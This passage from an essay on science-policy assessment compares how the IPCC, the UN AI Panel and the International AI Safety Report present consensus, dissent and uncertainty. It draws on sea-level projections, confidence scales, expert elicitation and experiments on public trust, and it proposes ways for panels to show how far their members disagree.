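The sentence on control names no country, and delegates would probably argue about its strength, including what counts as reliable and which systems are highly autonomous. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, as Jackson and colleagues note, so the Panel's authors would have trouble insisting on the exact wording. Governments with large AI companies might want to say that methods "are improving but remain limited". Some developing countries might ask for a matching sentence on the benefits of AI, so that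 the risk doesn't crowd out their priorities. Britain, whose prime minister has called for international agreement that humans must stay in control of AI, would probably defend the original. I expect the passage would survive and grow longer, as the one on the carbon budget did.

This could easily be wrong. If a government thought the sentence would be used to justify limits on its own AI developers, it would negotiate over the wording, and the sentence might be treated like Stavins's section. Hugging Face has also been breached since the Panel wrote the sentence. The Panel could now cite a real incident, which makes the sentence harder to dismiss but also makes its wording more consequential.

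The best test would be an actual approval session, with the experts' draft published beforehand. Researchers could mark which sentences name countries and which relate to an ongoing negotiation, then see which sentences delegates delete. If delegates were no more likely to delete those two kinds of sentences than the rest, the lesson I have drawn from Berlin would be wrong.

Researchers could run the same comparison now on the IPCC's summaries, since the drafts are public, using coders who haven't seen the final text. They could also give both AI sentences to groups of working diplomats and have some groups negotiate by consensus and others under a rule that keeps the experts' wording unless two-thirds vote to change it. A mock negotiation has lower stakes than a real one, so it would probably understate how hard delegates would fight, but it would at least show which sentence they try to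 change first.

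## What each arrangement does to consensus and dissent

A reader deciding how far to trust a finding needs to know who disagreed with it, and why. Governments may have disagreed with one another, governments may have disagreed with the authors, or scientists may have disagreed among themselves. Approved summaries and insulated reports treat these disputes differently:

| Who disagrees | In a summary that governments approve | In an insulated report |
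|---|---|---|
| Governments with one another | Delegates settle it in the wording, and occasionally a country enters a reservation | It stays out of the text and comes out later, when governments negotiate policy |
| Governments with the authors | The summary doesn't show it, but the IPCC publishes drafts and comments | Readers see it only if the authors publish comments or print a dissenter's note |
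| Scientists with one another | Authors rate the evidence and the agreement, though delegates can cut the sentence | Authors decide how much to show |

The summary approved in Berlin shows no sign that governments fought over income groups, because it omits the disputed figures. The UN AI Panel's report doesn't merge governments' positions in this way, so they remain separate and public.

The IPCC is more open about disputes between governments and authors than its critics tend to acknowledge, since its published drafts let researchers count what each ministry asked for and what it got. By contrast, outsiders still don't know what, if anything, the US government objected to in the 2026 Safety Report.

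Disagreement among scientists matters most for judging whether a finding is true. Keeping governments out of the drafting doesn't automatically reveal it.

### How the IPCC expresses doubt

Under a guidance note from 2010, IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can put a probability on a result, they also use fixed terms for its likelihood:

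| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2013 summary on physical science used these terms for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It put the value as "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence. "Likely" meant at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lay in that range, and "high confidence" meant there were thought to be good grounds for that judgment. The previous assessment had also given a best estimate of about 3°C. The 2013 summary gave none, and explained in a footnote that the lines of evidence didn't agree on one. By 2021 the evidence had converged enough for a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5–4°C.

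Governments approved the 2013 footnote along with everything else. A negotiated summary can therefore admit that scientists disagree, at least when no delegation minds.

Bommasani praises this vocabulary as a way to "honestly reflect disagreement without forcing artificial consensus". That description fits the agreement scale better than the confidence scale. "Medium confidence" can mean that experts agree about thin evidence, or that they have plenty of evidence and read it differently. A minister might want more research in the first case and a second opinion in the other. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by rating evidence and agreement separately, as they did with "medium evidence, low agreement" for the Kyoto Protocol.

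Readers also misjudge the IPCC's probability terms. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read IPCC sentences and took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

### The missing ice

The best-known case of scientists hiding uncertainty involves the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the last decade of the century, so the worst case seemed to have improved by almost 30 centimetres.

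The 2007 range for sea-level rise excluded any future acceleration in ice flow, because existing models couldn't reproduce the speed-up that satellites had shown in glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica. The text said that ice flow might add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper figures if it grew in line with warming, and that "larger values cannot be excluded", but the table had only the figures without this addition.

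In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors argued that the IPCC's drive for consensus leads its authors to play down the possibility that their models omit an important process. Experts can agree more easily on a range from the models they have than on an estimate for a process that nobody can model. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to give more weight to observations and theory, ask experts for their individual judgments, and report disagreements in full.

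Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and several of the report's authors defended it in the same journal. The report had been open about the gap, and there was no published basis for a better number. But the critics also had a point, because a coastal planner who copied 0.59 metres from the table without reading the whole passage would have been misled.

Later reports gradually brought the ice back:

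| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100, across all emissions scenarios | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Leaves out changes in West Antarctic ice flow; calls major loss this century very unlikely |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Leaves out faster ice flow; mentions it in the text |
| 2013 | 0.28–0.98 m | Includes some; says a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
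| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | Adds that a rise approaching 2 m under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out" |

The reports use different baselines and scenarios, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. In the last row, governments approved the 2-metre figure even though the experts had only low confidence in it. In this case the experts themselves had left the uncertainty out of the headline range, and line-by-line approval didn't stop them from including it later.

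### Erring on the side of least drama

Oppenheimer returned to the subject in 2013 with Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and Jessica O'Reilly. Their paper, *Climate Change Prediction*, argues that climate scientists are biased towards cautious estimates, a tendency it calls "erring on the side of least drama". In one of its comparisons, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been less than 2.

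They trace the bias to professional values such as restraint and scepticism. A scientist looks more foolish for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for underestimating one that does, because many others will have underestimated it too. Insulated panels draw on the same profession, so they would share the bias.

The evidence that climate scientists understate their findings is mixed. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen matched what happened, once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC has also overstated risks, as when its 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it had to retract. A 2010 review of the IPCC by the world's science academies found that its authors had sometimes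 expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence.

So "least drama" probably applies best to dramatic processes that scientists understand poorly, such as collapsing ice sheets. AI researchers have different habits, so it may not apply as well to loss of control over AI, even though that might seem to be a similar case. Some of the most famous AI researchers warn publicly of human extinction, and the one formal dissent printed in an international AI assessment was a complaint about too much drama.

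### Disagreement in the UN AI Panel's report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". Yet its preliminary report states only a broad consensus, which no member has to endorse in full. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it wasn't unanimous.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, published by the UN's AI Advisory Body in 2024, has nearly the same disclaimer as the Panel's, including the word "unilateral", but calls its position a "majority consensus". The Panel seems to have reused the text and replaced "majority" with "broad". A majority of the Panel's 40 members is at least 21, but "broad" could mean 25 or 39.

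Tucker and colleagues complain that the report presents a "smoothed" consensus. They slightly misquote its disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, when it leaves open that some or even all members do. Co-chair Maria Ressa did acknowledge differences between members, which she called evident, according to Inter Press Service, but she said they found a shared language in pursuing the science.

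The complaint is unfair to the section on economics, where the Panel reports that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and others, and explains their disagreement in a way an official could use. Most of the disagreement remains even when they assume the same pace of AI progress, because they differ over how labour markets would absorb that progress.

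The complaint is better supported elsewhere. In its overview, the Panel states that there are "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, without mentioning any dispute. In a box on the same subject fifteen pages later, it writes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections and "others contest that characterization", but it doesn't say who the others are or what they dispute.

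The Panel's outlook for AI has a similar problem. Under "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories", it lists short-, medium- and long-term developments that end in self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration", but these are successive stages of one trajectory. Many researchers expect slower progress, and the list doesn't include that possibility.

The section on evidence gaps mostly covers things nobody knows rather than things experts disagree about. It lists seven areas in which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, biological misuse and the effectiveness of governance. Forty experts could all agree, for example, that the evidence on biological misuse is thin. Loss of control isn't on the list, although the Panel treats it as a major risk and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is.

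The findings also have no standard confidence ratings. The Panel uses equally plain statements to report a measured benchmark score and to judge that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy. Readers can't tell how many members shared that judgment or how strongly they held it.

### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The UK government's principles give the Safety Report clearer instructions to explain where and why experts disagree. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), went further and said that its own contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

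The interim report ends with a page of "Differing views". Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was nominated by Ireland and was one of the 32 government and UN nominees. He thought the tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report said the future of AI wasn't predetermined, but worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

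In his other note, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, along with the range of possible regulation. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2026 edition instead had a narrower scope.

Seoighe's notes took up half a page of the report and delayed nobody. They show that at least one government's nominee found the text slanted. Softening a few adjectives in an approved summary would probably have hidden that. But Seoighe challenges only the report's tone and coverage, not any particular finding.

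The procedure also has a large gap, because only the nominees may add a note. The writers and senior advisers may not, although their scientific disagreements matter most. The advisers include Stuart Russell, who has long warned that humans could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. The interim report says that its contributors disagree, but it does not say who disagrees about what.

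The 2026 edition's table of contents includes no page of differing views, although a UK government notice updated in July 2025 still said that dissenters could have one. Perhaps none of the nominees wanted one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do present many disputes within the field, some of them precisely. One concerns the chance that AI will soon speed up its own development so much that six years of progress takes two. AI forecasting experts gave a median estimate of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, said 8%. In the report, forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. So part of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and an official can watch for evidence on that.

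Bengio and colleagues say economists disagree about jobs partly because they differ on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. This follows the instruction to explain why experts disagree. But they write that "some" economists expect one outcome and "others" argue for another, so the reader can't tell whether economists are evenly divided or only a few dissent.

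For AI progress up to 2030, the report uses four OECD scenarios, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. It calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. This is much more open than the UN Panel's single trajectory, but a range that wide rules out very little. METR's more recent figures make a standstill look much less plausible than it did when the report was written.

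### Should panels seek consensus at all?

The philosopher John Beatty examined an early case of hidden disagreement in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the 1950s, geneticists advising the US National Academy of Sciences had to recommend a limit on the public's exposure to radiation. They disagreed about how much genetic damage a given dose would do. But they feared they would lose their authority if they disagreed openly, so they weighed reporting their differences accurately against the advantages of presenting a united view.

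In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore go further and argue that unanimity is a poor reason to trust a panel. Members may agree because the evidence is overwhelming, or because they all trained in the same place or got tired of arguing. If a panel must be unanimous to be believed, its members also have a motive to conceal their doubts.

They think trust should depend on the quality of the discussion. They propose "deliberative acceptance", in which a minority still disagrees but feels it had a fair hearing and lets the conclusion stand as the group's. The panel then reports that the minority exists. Outsiders learn that the conclusion survived serious opposition, which is more reassuring than learning that nobody objected.

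The UN AI Panel's disclaimer allows members to let the text stand without endorsing all of it, as Beatty and Moore recommend, but the report doesn't identify the points on which a minority disagreed.

The strongest objection to publishing a divided report is that if 28 experts call a danger serious and 12 don't, a minister who wants to do nothing can quote the 12. Companies would also have a reason to cultivate dissenters, and one determined member could make a settled question look open.

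A panel's summary may have played down some members' concerns in 1983, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published *Changing Climate* as separately signed chapters. Some scientists were worried about warming, while the economists stressed uncertainty and adaptation. Naomi Oreskes and two co-authors argue that the summary followed the economists, and that the Reagan administration used it to dismiss more urgent warnings from the Environmental Protection Agency. Defenders of the committee's chair, William Nierenberg, reply that the summary reflected mainstream opinion at the time.

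A united report would have been harder to exploit, but only because it would have hidden the experts' disagreement. Stating the size of the minority and the grounds for its view is better protection. A minister can still quote the 12 experts, but opponents can then point to the 28 and explain why the 12 failed to persuade them.

Bommasani, who helped write the Safety Report, defends consensus on other grounds. He defines it as general agreement in a field that builds up with rigorous evidence, and thinks AI policy badly needs more of it. In his view, the Safety Report should stick to summarising evidence, and NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should organise the search for agreement. By his definition, 40 people who settle on a text in three months can at best describe a scientific consensus that already exists.

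### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Panels often fear that admitting uncertainty or disagreement will reduce public trust. Experiments suggest that the loss of trust is small when scientists state uncertainty as a number, and probably larger when they report disagreement among themselves.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, while others also saw a range or a verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly in response to the verbal warnings.

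Giving a range can even increase trust. In a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues, 1,174 Americans read a prediction of sea-level rise. Adding the best and worst cases to the most likely figure raised the share who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the text also said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when it has stated limits, which are hard for a panel to give when it writes about loss of control.

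Open disagreement looks riskier. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen told a sample of about 1,000 Americans about differing levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem, and reported in 2014 that even modest dissent reduced support for acting on it.

Claiming consensus doesn't achieve much either. In a 2024 study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Participants revised their estimates of the agreement considerably, by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by 0.10 at most, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action.

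Overstating certainty can also backfire later. In 2022 Eleonore Batteux and colleagues reported a trial in which 328 British adults read either a confident or a more guarded announcement about COVID-19 vaccines. All then learned that the vaccines might work less well than expected. Willingness to get vaccinated fell further among those who read the confident version. AI panels run this risk more than most panels do, since their findings may need revising within months.

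All these studies tested members of the public, but panels write mainly for officials. A civil servant who has to defend a policy in parliament may value an honest account of the dispute more than a survey respondent does, or may only want a statement to quote.

### Ways to bring disagreement into view

The UN AI Panel could ask its members for private estimates before they discuss a question, because people move towards a respected colleague's number once they hear it. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed this in 2011 with 144 students who estimated facts such as crime rates. Those who saw other people's answers converged and grew more confident, but did not become more accurate as a group.

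Sea-level researchers have used the method to estimate the risk that the IPCC left out in 2007. Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for individual estimates and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions. The results, published in 2019, implied a one-in-twenty chance that seas would rise by more than 2 metres by 2100 under high warming. The IPCC drew on them for its low-confidence projection in 2021.

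The weakness of a poll is that its result depends on who is asked. If catastrophic risk is prominent in the UN Panel's report because some members study it, as Tucker and colleagues suspect, then a poll of members would have the same slant, though the slant would be easier to see. It is also harder to devise test questions about loss of control than about ice.

Publishing only the range of answers can mislead. If half the members put a risk at about 5% and half at about 60%, the average is roughly 33%, which none of them believes. One extreme answer can also widen the range until it is almost uninformative. Plotting every estimate as an anonymous dot avoids both problems, and takes less space than a paragraph describing what "some experts" and "others" think.

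Minority statements can give members' reasons for disagreeing, which numerical estimates can't. Morse and colleagues would let states add dissent notes, but the panel's experts need them more. Each note should include the number of members who support it, so that a lone dissenter doesn't get as much prominence as a dozen, and the majority should answer it. Members may hesitate to sign a note that annoys a colleague or an employer, so the private estimates would still help show how much dissent the notes leave out.

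Finally, the Panel could define consensus, as Tucker and colleagues ask. It might reserve the word for findings that at least 36 of the 40 members support in a private vote, and print the count beside each main finding. Since the Panel writes its own rules of procedure, it could probably adopt such a threshold without seeking governments' approval.

A threshold tempts the supporters of a sentence with 30 votes to weaken it until six more members accept it, much as delegates do at the IPCC. "Reliable methods are lacking" might become "methods need further development", and the Panel could then announce a consensus weaker than what most of its members believe. Publishing the votes on both the original and final wording would show readers what members gave up to reach agreement.
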